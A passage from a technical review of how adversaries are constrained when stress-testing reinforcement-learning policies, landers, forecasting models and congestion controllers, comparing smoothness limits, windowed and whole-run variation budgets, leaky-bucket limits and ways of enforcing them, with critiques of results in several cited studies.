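| HalfCheetah | 3,671 | 6,516 | 8,468 | 3,287 |
| Hopper | 1,120 | 2,511 | 2,757 | 333 |
| HumanoidStandup | 102,839 | 129,183 | 130,305 | 73,428 |
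| Walker | 4,078 | 4,964 | 5,071 | 2,604 |

For all five robots, policies trained with gradual change did better against the drifting adversary than policies trained the usual way. Zouitine and colleagues conclude that the usual training makes policies too cautious because it prepares them for sudden changes that do not happen.

The drifting adversary did surprisingly little damage, however. For four of the five robots, TC-M2TD3's reward stayed within 10% of its average over fixed parameters, and in every case it stayed far above the reward under the worst fixed combination. An adversary free to choose the starting values could have picked that combination and kept it, since constant parameters satisfy any smoothness limit. The most likely explanation is that the adversary had to accept its starting values, as the formal definition requires, and that 0.001 per step was too slow to reach the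 dangerous region before the run ended. Under a limit this tight, the result depends largely on the starting values.

The difference matters most for Ant. With the worst fixed parameters, M2TD3 earned 2,323, while TC-M2TD3 earned −271. Training against slow drift left TC-M2TD3 with a serious weakness that tests against the drifting adversary did not reveal.

As Zouitine and colleagues trained their adversaries, the policies' rewards fell quickly and then levelled off, which they took as a sign that the adversaries had learned enough. But the levelling off shows only that the search stopped improving. In another of their tests, the parameters moved in a straight line from a random starting point to a corner of the allowed range over 1,000 steps, regardless of what the robot did. No parameter moved by more than 0.001 per step, yet TC-M2TD3's reward on Hopper fell to 2,228, compared with 2,511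 under the trained adversary. Unless the two tests began from different starting values or measured the limit differently, the trained adversary failed to find a more damaging drift.

### Bounded increments during a moon landing

Leiva-Vélez, Gaston-Rozado and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing*, also let their adversary choose increments. They simulated a lunar lander as a point mass moving in three dimensions. The adversary controls an external force, an error in the direction of thrust, and a loss of engine efficiency. Bounded increments keep these disturbances from jumping unrealistically. The adversary's only reward is the lander's final distance from the landing pad, so it can accept a small effect early in the descent if that leads to a larger miss at the end.

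The researchers first trained a landing policy without disturbances and then continued its training under random ones. Next they froze the policy and trained the adversary against it, with the same bounds on each disturbance. The adversary made the landings significantly less precise, even though the policy receives the current disturbances as part of its input.

Random training may miss this because independent pushes mostly cancel. The sum of 100 independent pushes of $+1$ or $-1$ is typically about 10 in size, while 100 pushes in the same direction add up to 100. Independent draws almost never produce a long run of pushes in one direction, so the policy gets little practice at resisting one. The experiment does not test this explanation directly. Its adversary was both smooth and designed to do harm, unlike the random disturbances, and it was not compared with an adversary that could change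 abruptly.

Leiva-Vélez and colleagues then alternated between training the lander and training the adversary. The resulting policy performed better under strong disturbances but lost some precision under mild ones. They describe the study as preliminary and suggest mixing calm, random and adversarial conditions during training to avoid that loss.

### A tighter limit that produced a stronger attack

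Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, studied smoothness limits on perturbations to what a robot senses and to the actions it carries out. They call perturbations that satisfy both a magnitude limit and a smoothness limit *temporally coupled*. Their motivating example is wind. An adversary with only a magnitude limit could make it blow hard to the southeast at one step and to the northwest at the next. They usually set the smoothness limit $r$ to a fifth of the magnitude limit $\varepsilon$, or a tenth for some of the simpler robots, so a perturbation needs at least 10 or 20 steps to cross its full range.

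Liang and colleagues' training method, GRAD, builds up a set of policies and a set of adversaries. Each new policy learns to do well against a mixture of the existing adversaries, and each new adversary learns to damage a mixture of the existing policies. To evaluate a finished policy, they trained a fresh adversary against it. They trained each kind of policy ten times and reported the one with the median robustness, so that a lucky run wouldn't make a method look better than it is.

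Under coupled attacks on the sensor readings, GRAD's average reward was 45% higher than the strongest alternative's. When the adversary changed Humanoid's actions instead, GRAD's advantage was 40% with a smoothness limit and 17% without one. GRAD's policies had trained against coupled attacks, so some advantage under them is expected, but the gain without a smoothness limit suggests that the policies learned to resist more than one kind of attack.

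WocaR-PPO is an earlier training method that prepares a policy for the worst readings within a magnitude limit, with no smoothness limit. Liang and colleagues attacked a WocaR-PPO policy under a range of smoothness limits $r$. The attack did the most damage when $r$ was about 0.02. It did less when $r$ was close to zero, as expected, but it also did less as $r$ rose above 0.02, even though a larger $r$ gives the adversary more freedom.

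Loosening a limit cannot make the true worst case milder. Unless the drop is random variation between runs, the adversaries with looser limits must have missed the worst perturbations available to them.

Liang and colleagues offer two explanations for the strength of coupled attacks. One is that a smoothness limit narrows the choices at each step and so makes a good attack easier to find, which fits the argument above. How a learning adversary explores may also matter. An adversary that tries random perturbations under a loose limit will mostly produce jitter, whose effects tend to cancel. Under a tight limit, even random perturbations keep the same direction for a while, so the adversary learns early what a sustained push can do.

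Their other explanation is that a robot loses its balance more easily under a steady push in one direction than under pushes that alternate between left and right. This helps explain why the successful attack worked. Under attacks without a smoothness limit, the WocaR-PPO robot kept its basic stability, but under coupled attacks it tended to fall to one side. It cannot explain why looser limits produced weaker attacks, since adversaries under those limits could also have pushed steadily.

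The weakness is therefore real, and it is not specific to smooth perturbations. The damaging sequence stays within the magnitude limit, so the adversary could have used it in the ordinary test that WocaR-PPO had seemed to pass. That test overstated the policy's robustness because its adversary never found the steady push. A smoothness limit can thus be worth adding even when the tester does not care about realism, because it directs the search towards attacks that a less restricted adversary tends to miss.

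GRAD's own policies performed about equally well as $r$ increased. This is encouraging, but the adversaries with loose limits may have missed the best attack on GRAD, as the same kind of adversary did with WocaR-PPO.

In a further test, Liang and colleagues applied the smoothness limit to the average of the last ten perturbations. If this means that each new perturbation must lie within $r$ of that average, the rule slows drift but permits larger rapid oscillations, which is the opposite of what an ordinary smoothness limit does. When the perturbation rises steadily by $g$ per step, the average lags $5.5g$ behind the current value, so the fastest steady rise is $r/5.5$ per step instead of $r$. A perturbation that alternates around zero has an average of zero, so its amplitude can reach $r$ instead of $r/2$. GRAD kept its lead under this attack too, scoring 2,736 on Humanoid compared with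 2,017 for WocaR-PPO.

### A smoothness limit that loosens during the run

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, start from the same definition but let the smoothness limit depend on what the adversary has just done:

$$r_t = r_{t-1} + \alpha\,\|\delta_{t-1}\|, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

The size of a perturbation is never negative, so the limit never tightens. It loosens after each step with a nonzero perturbation and otherwise stays the same.

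Xu and colleagues intend this because they want to represent attacks that grow stronger over time, such as a false position signal that pushes a warehouse robot further and further off course. But a fixed smoothness limit already lets a perturbation build up to $\varepsilon$. A growing limit speeds up the build-up and eventually allows the abrupt reversals that a smoothness limit is supposed to prevent. With $\varepsilon = 1$, a starting limit of 0.2 and $\alpha = 0.1$, a perturbation that starts at zero and grows as fast as possible in one direction reaches full size at the fourth step. By the 21st step, the smoothness limit has passed 2, so the perturbation can jump anywhere within the magnitude limit.

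Xu and colleagues do not report the values of $\alpha$ or the starting limit, so it is unclear how long the limit mattered in their tests. Their description of the optimisation adds to the uncertainty because it keeps the false reading within a distance $r_t$ of the true one, which would limit the perturbation's size instead of its rate of change.

TCRL trains policies that must earn a reward while keeping a safety cost low, where the cost comes from events such as crossing a boundary. Xu and colleagues tested it on two simulated robots, a ball and a car, which had to either circle a hazard or run along a bounded track. Their coupled adversary tries to lower the reward and raise the cost. They also used an uncoupled adversary, with the same magnitude limit but no smoothness limit, that tries only to raise the cost. For policies trained with TCRL, the results were:

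| Task | Reward, no attack | Reward, coupled attack | Cost, coupled attack | Cost, uncoupled attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 669 | 709 | 3.84 | 15.56 |
| Ball, run | 1,032 | 1,155 | 1.56 | 6.62 |
| Car, circle | 161 | 177 | 2.38 | 7.58 |
| Car, run | 760 | 900 | 0.18 | 0.72 |

Without an attack, the cost was zero in all four tasks. Under the coupled attack, TCRL had a lower cost in every task than the three other training methods tested. Xu and colleagues conclude that TCRL withstands worst-case coupled perturbations.

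The results in the table are reason to doubt that the coupled adversary came close to the worst case. It was supposed to lower the reward, but the reward rose in all four tasks. Xu and colleagues attribute this to TCRL's cautious behaviour, which gives up some reward in normal conditions. But a perturbation of zero satisfies every limit, so the adversary could always have left the readings unchanged. In the car-run task, the attack raised the reward by 140 and the cost by 0.18. The adversary's objective gives cost less weight than reward, so leaving the readings unchanged would have scored better on that objective.

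The uncoupled adversary caused three to four times as much cost in every task. A policy trained directly against that adversary had the opposite weakness in the two ball tasks, where its cost was 8.58 and 4.58 under the uncoupled attack but 25.32 and 29.32 under the coupled one.

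## Limits on variation over a window or a whole run

After rejecting the trace that kept jumping between 1 and 96 Mbps, Chen and colleagues gave CCLab's bandwidth adversary a budget for change. If $b_t$ is the bandwidth at step $t$, the average change over the last $k$ steps must never exceed a budget $d$:

$$\frac{|b_t - b_{t-1}| + |b_{t-1} - b_{t-2}| + \dots + |b_{t-k+1} - b_{t-k}|}{k} \le d.$$

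A smoothness limit of $d$ implies this rule, because changes that are each at most $d$ cannot average more than $d$. The rule does not imply the smoothness limit, because an adversary that keeps the bandwidth constant for $k-1$ steps of a window can change it by up to $kd$ in the remaining step. With $d = 5$ and $k = 10$, the bandwidth can jump by 50 Mbps in one step, a change that would take ten steps under a smoothness limit of 5.

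### What a budget of 48 Mbps allows

In the published experiment, the bandwidth ranges from 1 to 96 Mbps and the budget is 48. A jump across the whole range is 95 Mbps, just under the 96 Mbps allowed over two steps. If $k$ is even, the adversary can make a full jump at every second step for the entire run by repeating the pattern 1, 1, 96, 96. The change per step then averages 47.5 Mbps in every window. The trace that Chen and colleagues judged unrealistic made a full jump at nearly every step, so the budget can halve the number of such jumps without making them smaller.

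Longer windows allow bursts of the original behaviour. With $k = 10$, the adversary can make five full jumps in a row and then hold still for five steps. With $k = 100$, it can make fifty in a row. Only $k = 1$ rules out full jumps, because the rule then becomes a smoothness limit of 48.

Chen and colleagues state neither $k$ nor the length of a step, so readers cannot tell from the budget alone which traces the adversary could use. A longer window can also forbid traces that a shorter one allows. A window of two steps allows a full jump at every second step, but a window of three does not, because some windows would contain two jumps and average 63.3. A window of three does allow a jump of 95 followed immediately by one of 49, which a window of two forbids. The longer window is certain to be at least as loose only when its length is a multiple of the shorter one's.

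The adversary did not necessarily exploit any of this. The trace built against the low-priority controller TCP LP, for example, consisted of slow waves. A wave that takes five steps to cross the whole range changes by 19 Mbps per step, well within the budget. Random traces seldom reach the budget either, unless $k$ is very small. Two independent draws between 1 and 96 differ by 31.7 Mbps on average, so the random traces met the same limit as the adversary's but typically used only two thirds of the budget.

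### Six controllers under the same budget

The bandwidth experiment covers the learned controllers Orca and Canopy and four that follow hand-written rules: Cubic, Vegas, Illinois and TCP LP. Chen and colleagues trained a separate adversary against each one. From the traces that each adversary produced, they kept the one that lowered its target's utilisation most while keeping queuing delay above the threshold. They then replayed that trace on all six controllers, with three runs each. For comparison, they ran every controller three times on each of ten random traces. Utilisation, in percent, was as follows:

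| Controller | Random traces | Trace built for this controller | Most damaging trace (and its target) | Largest loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy | 89.69 | 82.72 | 82.72 (Canopy) | 7.0 |
| Orca | 95.58 | 85.49 | 83.45 (Illinois) | 12.1 |
| Vegas | 65.16 | 48.42 | 48.42 (Vegas) | 16.7 |
| Illinois | 98.69 | 83.60 | 80.25 (Vegas) | 18.4 |
| Cubic | 94.50 | 86.79 | 75.68 (Vegas) | 18.8 |
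| TCP LP | 85.58 | 75.40 | 55.95 (Canopy) | 29.6 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the learned controllers are more robust. The largest losses support this conclusion, but it depends on having replayed each trace on every controller. On the traces built for them, Cubic lost 7.7 points, Orca 10.1, Canopy 7.0 and TCP LP 10.2. If the researchers had tested each controller only on its own trace, Cubic would have looked more robust than Orca and close to Canopy, and TCP LP's severe weakness would have looked ordinary.

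The delay figures suggest why some dedicated adversaries did poorly. Cubic's adversary had to keep queuing delay above about 12 milliseconds, and its trace pushed the delay to 44. The extra delay earned no reward and probably made it harder to reduce utilisation, because a link with a long queue always has packets to send. The trace built for Vegas kept Cubic's delay at 15 milliseconds and cut its utilisation 11 points further than Cubic's own trace did. Chen and colleagues likewise suggest that lower delay helped the transferred traces reduce utilisation.

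A trace that harms one controller can help another. For example, Orca's trace raised TCP LP's utilisation from 85.6% to 90.5%, though with much longer queues.

The losses in the table also somewhat overstate the optimiser's effect. They compare the worst of six traces with the average of ten, and the worst of six random traces would also fall below the average. The published results do not include the spread among the random traces.

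Chen and colleagues first guessed that the learned controllers had an advantage because they adjust their congestion windows more smoothly. They tested this by applying the same windowed average to each controller's congestion window during the trace built for Canopy. The guess was wrong, as the average change was 6,545 for Orca and 7,149 for Canopy, compared with 158 to 951 for the other four controllers. They now attribute the advantage to faster and better-timed adjustments.

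Timing is a more plausible explanation than large adjustments, which are not enough on their own. Illinois and TCP LP changed their windows about five times as much as Cubic and Vegas did, but on that trace Illinois lost 15 points, about the same as Vegas, and TCP LP lost 30. In one plotted example, Orca's window rises and falls with the available bandwidth, while Cubic's follows it only loosely.

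TCP LP's losses are also partly due to its being designed to give way to other traffic. It halves its window, or cuts it to almost nothing, when delay suggests congestion. It then rebuilds the window slowly, and the adversary's repeated waves trigger the next cut before it has recovered. Orca used 93% of the bandwidth on the same trace.

### One budget for a whole episode

A tester can also limit the adversary's total effort and ignore how abruptly it acts. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, let an adversary falsify a learned policy's observations subject to one budget for the whole episode, meaning one complete run of the task:

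$$\sqrt{\sum_t \|\delta_t\|_2^2} \le B.$$

With $B = 1$ and 100 steps, the adversary can perturb one observation by 1 or every observation by 0.1. The better choice depends on the system. If the system adds up its perturbations, a single perturbation of 1 moves the state by 1, while a hundred of 0.1 move it by 10. Spreading them out has this advantage because squaring makes small perturbations use less of the budget relative to their size. A budget on the plain sum $\sum_t |\delta_t|$ would remove the advantage, since both plans would then move the state by the same amount.

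Concentrating the budget works better when only a few decisions matter. In the video game Pong, a wrong move loses the player a point when the ball is close to the paddle but hardly matters when the ball is far away. Kumar and colleagues' attack therefore saves its budget for observations where the policy's own estimates indicate that a wrong action would be harmful enough.

Their defence, policy smoothing, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation. Suppose that without an attack the smoothed policy reaches some total reward with probability at least $p$. Under any attack within the budget, it still reaches that reward with probability at least

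$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $p = 0.9$, the guarantee is 0.61 when $B = \sigma$ and 0.24 when $B = 2\sigma$. It holds even if the adversary adapts to everything the policy has done so far. In the proof, the worst case is an adversary that spends its entire budget on one number in the first observation. Kumar and colleagues construct an environment in which that attack achieves the bound exactly, but in most real tasks the first observation matters much less.

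The guarantee weakens quickly when it must cover a per-step limit. An adversary that perturbs each of $T$ observations by $\varepsilon$ uses a budget of $\varepsilon\sqrt{T}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1\sigma$ and $p = 0.9$, the guaranteed probability is 0.61 after 100 steps and 0.03 after 1,000. Kumar and colleagues report that their guarantees do not scale with the length of the game, and their main Pong experiment ends after one point, or roughly 100 steps.

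Within that range, the guarantees can be useful. In Pong and in Cartpole, which involves balancing a pole on a moving cart, the smoothed policies' guaranteed reward was higher than the reward undefended policies earned under attack. The smoothed policies earned much more under attack than the guaranteed reward, but Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the guarantee was loose or because the attack was weak.

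Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of budget in *CAMP in the Odyssey*. They train a policy to widen the gap between its estimated values for the best and second-best actions, so that the adversary needs a larger perturbation to change the decision. In one version of Cartpole, this training doubled the guaranteed return for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0 at one noise level.

The attacks by Wang and colleagues carry any unused budget forward to the next step. One of the two attack algorithms uses less at each step, so it can perturb more observations and sometimes do more damage. But both start using their budget at the first step, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that neither saves it for the steps where it would reduce the reward most. The returns they measured under attack may therefore overstate how well the policies withstand the full set of allowed perturbations.

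### Limiting how many steps the adversary can alter

In their tests of forecasting models, Zhang and colleagues combined a magnitude limit with a limit on the share of time steps that the adversary may alter:

$$\|\delta\|_0 \le rL, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $\|\delta\|_0$ is the number of altered values, $L$ is the length of the input series, and $r$ is the permitted fraction. They argue that one norm cannot control both how many values change and how much each one changes.

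This kind of limit makes the search harder because the adversary must decide which values to alter. With 128 values and $r = 0.25$, there are about $10^{30}$ ways to choose 32 of them. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by altering the last 32. This is a reasonable shortcut because they had found that forecasts are generally most sensitive to the most recent values, but another choice could do more damage. One model, Moirai, was consistently sensitive at certain other positions.

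When the adversary only tried to make the forecast less accurate, the error grew as either limit loosened. When it tried to steer the forecast towards a chosen target, the benefit of loosening the limits levelled off, and looser limits sometimes left the forecast further from the target. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to oversteering. But looser limits still allow every attack that tighter limits allow, so the search must have missed the best one.

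A limit on the fraction of altered values also lets the adversary alter more values as the input gets longer. At $r = 0.5$, lengthening the input from 128 to 512 values raises that number from 64 to 256. Under one attack, the forecast error grew more than sevenfold. Zhang and colleagues conclude that longer inputs give the adversary more to attack. To test whether length itself makes models more vulnerable, they would also need to hold the number of altered values fixed.

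Limits on the number of altered steps favour isolated spikes, which a smoothness limit would flatten. If the perturbation can change by at most 0.2 per step, an adversary that may alter nine consecutive steps can raise it from zero to 1.0 and return it to zero, whereas an adversary that may alter one step can raise it only to 0.2.

### A long-run rate plus a burst

Network theorists have used limits over many time scales since the 1990s. *Network Utility Maximization in Adversarial Environments* (2017) traces them from Rene Cruz's early work to adversarial queueing theory, in which an adversary decides when packets enter a network and researchers ask whether the queues stay bounded. Banicescu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Contention Resolution*, describe two versions of the adversary. A *window adversary* has a limit for one fixed window length, like CCLab's.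 A *leaky-bucket adversary* has a limit for intervals of every length. In any $t$ consecutive steps it can inject at most

$$\rho t + \sigma$$

packets. Miller and Patt-Shamir (2017), in *Buffer Size for Routing Limited-Rate Adversarial Traffic*, explain that $\rho$ bounds the long-term rate and $\sigma$ the burstiness. Over $t$ steps the average is at most $\rho + \sigma/t$, which approaches $\rho$ as $t$ grows, as *Broadcasting on Adversarial Multiple Access Channels* (2021) points out.

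The name comes from a bucket that leaks at a constant rate and must never overflow. If $x_t$ is the amount added at step $t$, the water level is

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + x_t - \rho), \qquad W_0 = 0,$$

and the adversary must keep $W_t \le \sigma$. This single running total enforces the limit for intervals of every length.

The same rule works for changes in bandwidth, with $x_t = |b_t - b_{t-1}|$. If $\rho = 10$ and $\sigma = 85$, a full jump of 95 Mbps fills the bucket. The adversary then has to keep the bandwidth constant for nine steps before it can make another full jump.

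CCLab's rule also combines a rate with a burst, though less explicitly. Under a budget $d$ and a window of $k$ steps, the total change in any $t$ steps is at most $dt + (k-1)d$. The published budget of 48 therefore sets the long-run rate, but the size of the burst also depends on $k$, which is unpublished.

The leaky-bucket version of that limit allows every trace that the window version allows, and some others. *Maximum Throughput of Multiple Access Channels in Adversarial Environments* (2018) uses this to show that an algorithm that copes with leaky-bucket adversaries also copes with window adversaries, and that if a window adversary can defeat every algorithm, so can a leaky-bucket one. When packets arrive at the channel's full capacity, there is no spare time to clear a burst. *Adversarial Multiple Access Channels with Individual Injection Rates* (2013) reports that the difference between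 the two versions then has practical consequences, even in small systems.

The rate and the burst affect queues differently. *Maximum Throughput* presents an algorithm that keeps the number of queued packets for $n$ stations within a constant multiple of $n^2$ plus the burstiness. A larger burst can therefore lengthen the queues under this algorithm but cannot make them grow without bound.

Packets can still pile up when traffic has no bursts. Miller and Patt-Shamir consider a line of $n$ nodes in which each node forwards a packet whenever it has one. Even with $\sigma = 0$, the smoothest traffic their model permits, some nodes may need room for a number of packets proportional to $n$. The reason is much the same as the reason a constant disturbance is effective against a system that accumulates its input.

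Testers can apply this limit to disturbances too. In *Adaptive Packet Scheduling over a Wireless Channel under Constrained Jamming*, Fernández Anta, Georgiou and colleagues study an adversary that jams a wireless link. They limit both the rate at which it can jam packets and the length of each burst of jams.

### Variation budgets for a whole run

*Network Utility Maximization* then drops the window and limits only the total over the run. Researchers have worked out the consequences of this limit most fully for optimisation problems that change over time.

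Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, consider someone who must choose a point $x$ at every step and pay a cost $f_t(x)$. The cost function is unknown and may change, and the decision-maker gets only noisy feedback about it. An adversary chooses the functions, subject to a *variation budget* $V_T$:

$$\sum_{t=2}^{T} \sup_x |f_t(x) - f_{t-1}(x)| \le V_T.$$

The supremum is the largest change in cost at any point. The adversary can use the budget on one large jump, slow drift, or a mixture. Besbes and colleagues measure performance by *regret*, the extra cost over that of someone who knows every function in advance and always chooses the best point.

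For convex costs and noisy measurements of their slope, the lowest worst-case regret that any policy can guarantee grows in proportion to $V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. If the costs never change, it grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. Leaving out constant factors, a run of 10,000 steps gives:

| Variation budget | Regret over the run | Regret per step |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 464 | 0.05 |
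| 100 | 2,154 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.00 |

The formula covers the range from nearly constant environments to those that an adversary can change substantially at every step. Even a small fixed budget raises the growth rate from $T^{1/2}$ to $T^{2/3}$.

A simple policy achieves this rate. It takes a learning algorithm designed for a fixed benchmark and restarts it every $\Delta$ steps. Each batch adds regret of about $\sqrt{\Delta}$ relative to the best fixed choice for that batch, and there are about $T/\Delta$ batches. Because the best choice may change within a batch, the policy incurs up to $2\Delta V_T$ more. The total is roughly

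$$\frac{T}{\sqrt{\Delta}} + 2\Delta V_T.$$

Restarting more often keeps the algorithm's information current but discards more of what it has learned. The two terms balance when $\Delta$ is about $(T/V_T)^{2/3}$, and both are then proportional to $V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. For 10,000 steps, the algorithm should restart about every 464 steps with a budget of $V_T = 1$ and about every 22 steps with a budget of $V_T = 100$.

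To prove that no policy can do better, Besbes and colleagues construct an adversary that divides the run into blocks and picks one of two almost flat cost functions at random at the start of each. The functions are so similar that, for much of the block, noise hides which one is in force. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) uses a similar construction for a learner that repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards, and finds the same dependence on the budget and the length of the run. In both proofs the adversary makes occasional changes that are hard to detect, so a tester who looks only for large swings could miss an effective way to use a variation budget.

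These results describe the best possible policy, and a particular system under test may do much worse, but they show that some loss is unavoidable. Besbes and colleagues prove that if $V_T$ grows in proportion to $T$, every policy's worst-case regret does too. A fixed limit on the average change per step allows this growth, because an average of $d$ over $T$ steps adds up to $dT$. Congestion control does not match their mathematical problem exactly, but the result suggests that no controller would fully adapt to a CCLab adversary however long the run lasted, and that a moderate loss of utilisation is not necessarily a design flaw.

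The same numerical budget can also allow quite different sequences depending on how the tester measures change, just as the same number can for magnitude limits. The supremum counts a change in cost at its full size even if it affects only a tiny range of decisions. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization under $L_{p,q}$-Variation Measures* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2017) proposes measures that give less weight to changes confined to short periods or small parts of the range.

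### Constant offsets

Limits on change do not restrict a perturbation that stays constant. In the variation budget of Besbes and colleagues, the sum begins at the second step, so the adversary's choice of the first cost function uses none of the budget. In CCLab's bandwidth test, a link that stays at 1 Mbps for the whole run has an average change of zero. If an adversary makes a sensor read 5% too high throughout the run, only a limit on magnitude or effort can prevent it.

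Four perturbations over 100 steps, each with a maximum size of 1, show how differently the limits treat them:

| Perturbation | Largest change in one step | Total change | Effort, $\sqrt{\sum \delta_t^2}$ | Steps altered | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant $+1$ | 0 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| Alternating $+1$, $-1$ | 2 | 198 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| One spike of $+1$ mid-run | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
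| Steady rise from 0 to 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 5.8 | 99 | 0.5 |

Limits on effort or on the number of altered steps restrict the constant offset and the alternating perturbation equally. A limit on the mean restricts the offset but not the alternating perturbation.

Whether a test needs such a limit depends partly on the measure of damage. Utilisation is a share of the available bandwidth, so a slow link does not automatically lower it. But a controller may use slow links more or less efficiently than fast ones. Chen and colleagues set no limit on average bandwidth and do not report the averages of the adversarial traces. Their random draws average about 48.5 Mbps. If the adversarial traces had a very different average, some of the losses could come from the bandwidth's level rather than its variation.

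*CC-Fuzz* (2022), another tool for testing congestion controllers, avoids this by fixing the total number of packets the link can serve during a run. Every trace then has the same average bandwidth, and the adversary can choose only when the capacity is available. The tool also uses a heuristic to limit long-term variation.

A less rigid approach is to set both a minimum and a maximum for the total. The ordinary leaky-bucket rule sets only a maximum, which suits an adversary that does harm by sending too much traffic, but one that controls bandwidth can also do harm by supplying too little. *Bankrupting DoS Attackers* (2022) introduces a two-sided version called the rain-barrel model, in which the number of legitimate jobs arriving in any $t$ seconds must lie between $\rho t/b - b$ and $b\rho t + b$. With $\rho = 10$ and $b = 2$, between 498 and 2,002 jobs must arrive in any 100 seconds.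 Applied to bandwidth, the minimum would stop the adversary from keeping bandwidth very low for long.

For input perturbations, the tester can limit the mean error directly. If real sensors have a constant bias, the limit must be loose enough to allow it. Limiting the mean only over the whole run still lets error build up partway through. For example, the adversary can hold the perturbation at $+1$ for 50 steps and at $-1$ for the next 50. The mean is zero, but halfway through, the perturbation will have moved a system that sums its inputs by 50. Requiring the mean over every ten steps to stay between $-0.1$ and $+0.1$ limits that movement to 5.

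## Enforcing the limits and excluding meaningless failures

When an adversary chooses its perturbations one at a time, the test software has to keep the whole sequence admissible as the run unfolds. This is fairly simple for a single number such as bandwidth, because each limit allows an interval of next values. Let $b_{t-1}$ be the bandwidth at the previous step. At step $t$ the software does the following:

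1. It takes the range $[b_{\min}, b_{\max}]$ from the magnitude limit.
2. It takes $[b_{t-1} - r,\; b_{t-1} + r]$ from the smoothness limit.
3. It adds up the last $k-1$ changes and subtracts the sum from $kv$, the total change that the variability limit allows in a window of $k$ steps. If $R_t$ remains, the limit allows $[b_{t-1} - R_t,\; b_{t-1} + R_t]$.
4. It intersects the three intervals to get a lowest value $L_t$ and a highest value $U_t$.
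5. It converts the adversary's output $u_t$, a number between $-1$ and $1$, into a bandwidth in that interval:

$$b_t = L_t + \frac{u_t + 1}{2}\,(U_t - L_t).$$

Suppose bandwidth must stay between 1 and 96 Mbps and may change by at most 20 Mbps per step, and its average change over any four steps may not exceed 10 Mbps, or 40 Mbps in total. The bandwidth is now 85 Mbps, and the last three changes were 15, 0 and 10 Mbps.

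| Limit | Calculation | Allowed next values (Mbps) |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | fixed range | 1 to 96 |
| Smoothness | 85 ± 20 | 65 to 105 |
| Variability | 85 ± (40 − 25) | 70 to 100 |
| All three | intersection | 70 to 96 |

An output of $-1$ gives 70 Mbps, 0 gives 83 and $1$ gives 96.

The adversary's earlier changes can restrict its later ones. Under the same limits, suppose the bandwidth has been steady at 60 Mbps and the adversary lowers it by 20 Mbps twice in a row. It has then used its full budget of 40 Mbps, so the bandwidth must stay at 20 Mbps for the next two steps, whatever the controller does. A good adversary learns to save some of its budget, which it can do only if its observations include the amount left.

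With these three limits, the interval can shrink to a point but never becomes empty, because repeating the previous value is always allowed. The interval can become empty if a limit can force the sequence to move. Suppose an input perturbation may be up to 5% of the true reading and may change by at most 1 per step. With a true reading of 100, the adversary can build up a perturbation of 5. If the true reading then drops to 40, the magnitude limit requires a perturbation between $-2$ and $2$, while the smoothness limit requires one between 4 and 6. No value satisfies both, so the tester has to decide in advance which limit to relax.

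A limit on the mean can become impossible to meet long before any interval is empty. Suppose a run has ten steps, a magnitude limit of 1, a smoothness limit of 0.2 and a mean that must end up between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. If the adversary starts with 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, each value looks acceptable when it is chosen. But even if the perturbation then falls as fast as it can, the mean will be 0.26. The fourth value should have been at most 0.57. To prevent this, the software has to check that there is still at least one valid way to finish the run before it accepts a value.

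### Clipping, increments and penalties

Instead of rescaling the adversary's output, the software can clip it, replacing any value outside the limits with the nearest allowed one. Clipping also guarantees compliance, but in the bandwidth example it turns proposals of 5, 30 and 60 Mbps all into 70, so the adversary learns nothing about which was better. Rescaling keeps different outputs distinct, but the same output corresponds to different bandwidths at different steps, so the adversary also needs to observe the ends of the allowed interval.

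Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, map their adversary's output to bandwidth on a logarithmic scale, because controllers respond more to ratios of bandwidth than to absolute differences. On a range of 1 to 96 Mbps, the middle output then gives about 10 Mbps, compared with 48.5 Mbps on a linear scale, so the adversary has much finer control over slow links.

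If a perturbation consists of several numbers under Euclidean limits, the software can first shrink the proposed perturbation to satisfy the magnitude limit. It can then shorten the change from the previous perturbation until the other two limits hold. The second step cannot break the magnitude limit, because it moves the proposal in a straight line towards the previous perturbation, which already satisfies that limit.

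Adversaries that output increments, like those in the robot and moon-landing experiments, satisfy a smoothness limit automatically. The software still has to clip the running total to the allowed range and track any variability budget.

All of these methods impose hard limits, which the adversary cannot break. Under a penalty, or soft limit, the adversary loses reward for exceeding the limit, and it will exceed it whenever the extra damage gains more than the penalty takes away. Suppose the smoothness limit is 5 Mbps per step and the penalty is 0.1 points for each Mbps beyond it. The penalty for a jump of 35 Mbps is 3 points, so an adversary that gains 5 points of damage from the jump will make it. Doubling the penalty would prevent that jump but not one that gains 7 points. A penalty can suit a tester who wants to see the trade-off, as in the flickering attacks on video recognition. But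 a tester who uses a penalty and reports results "under a limit of 5 Mbps" has to check the finished sequences and discard those that exceeded it.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, discourage large disturbances without a separate penalty. In their training method, CoDRA, the adversary maximises a ratio:

$$\frac{\text{accumulated cost}}{\text{accumulated squared disturbance}}.$$

Doubling a force quadruples its square, so the adversary gains from doubling it only if the cost more than quadruples.

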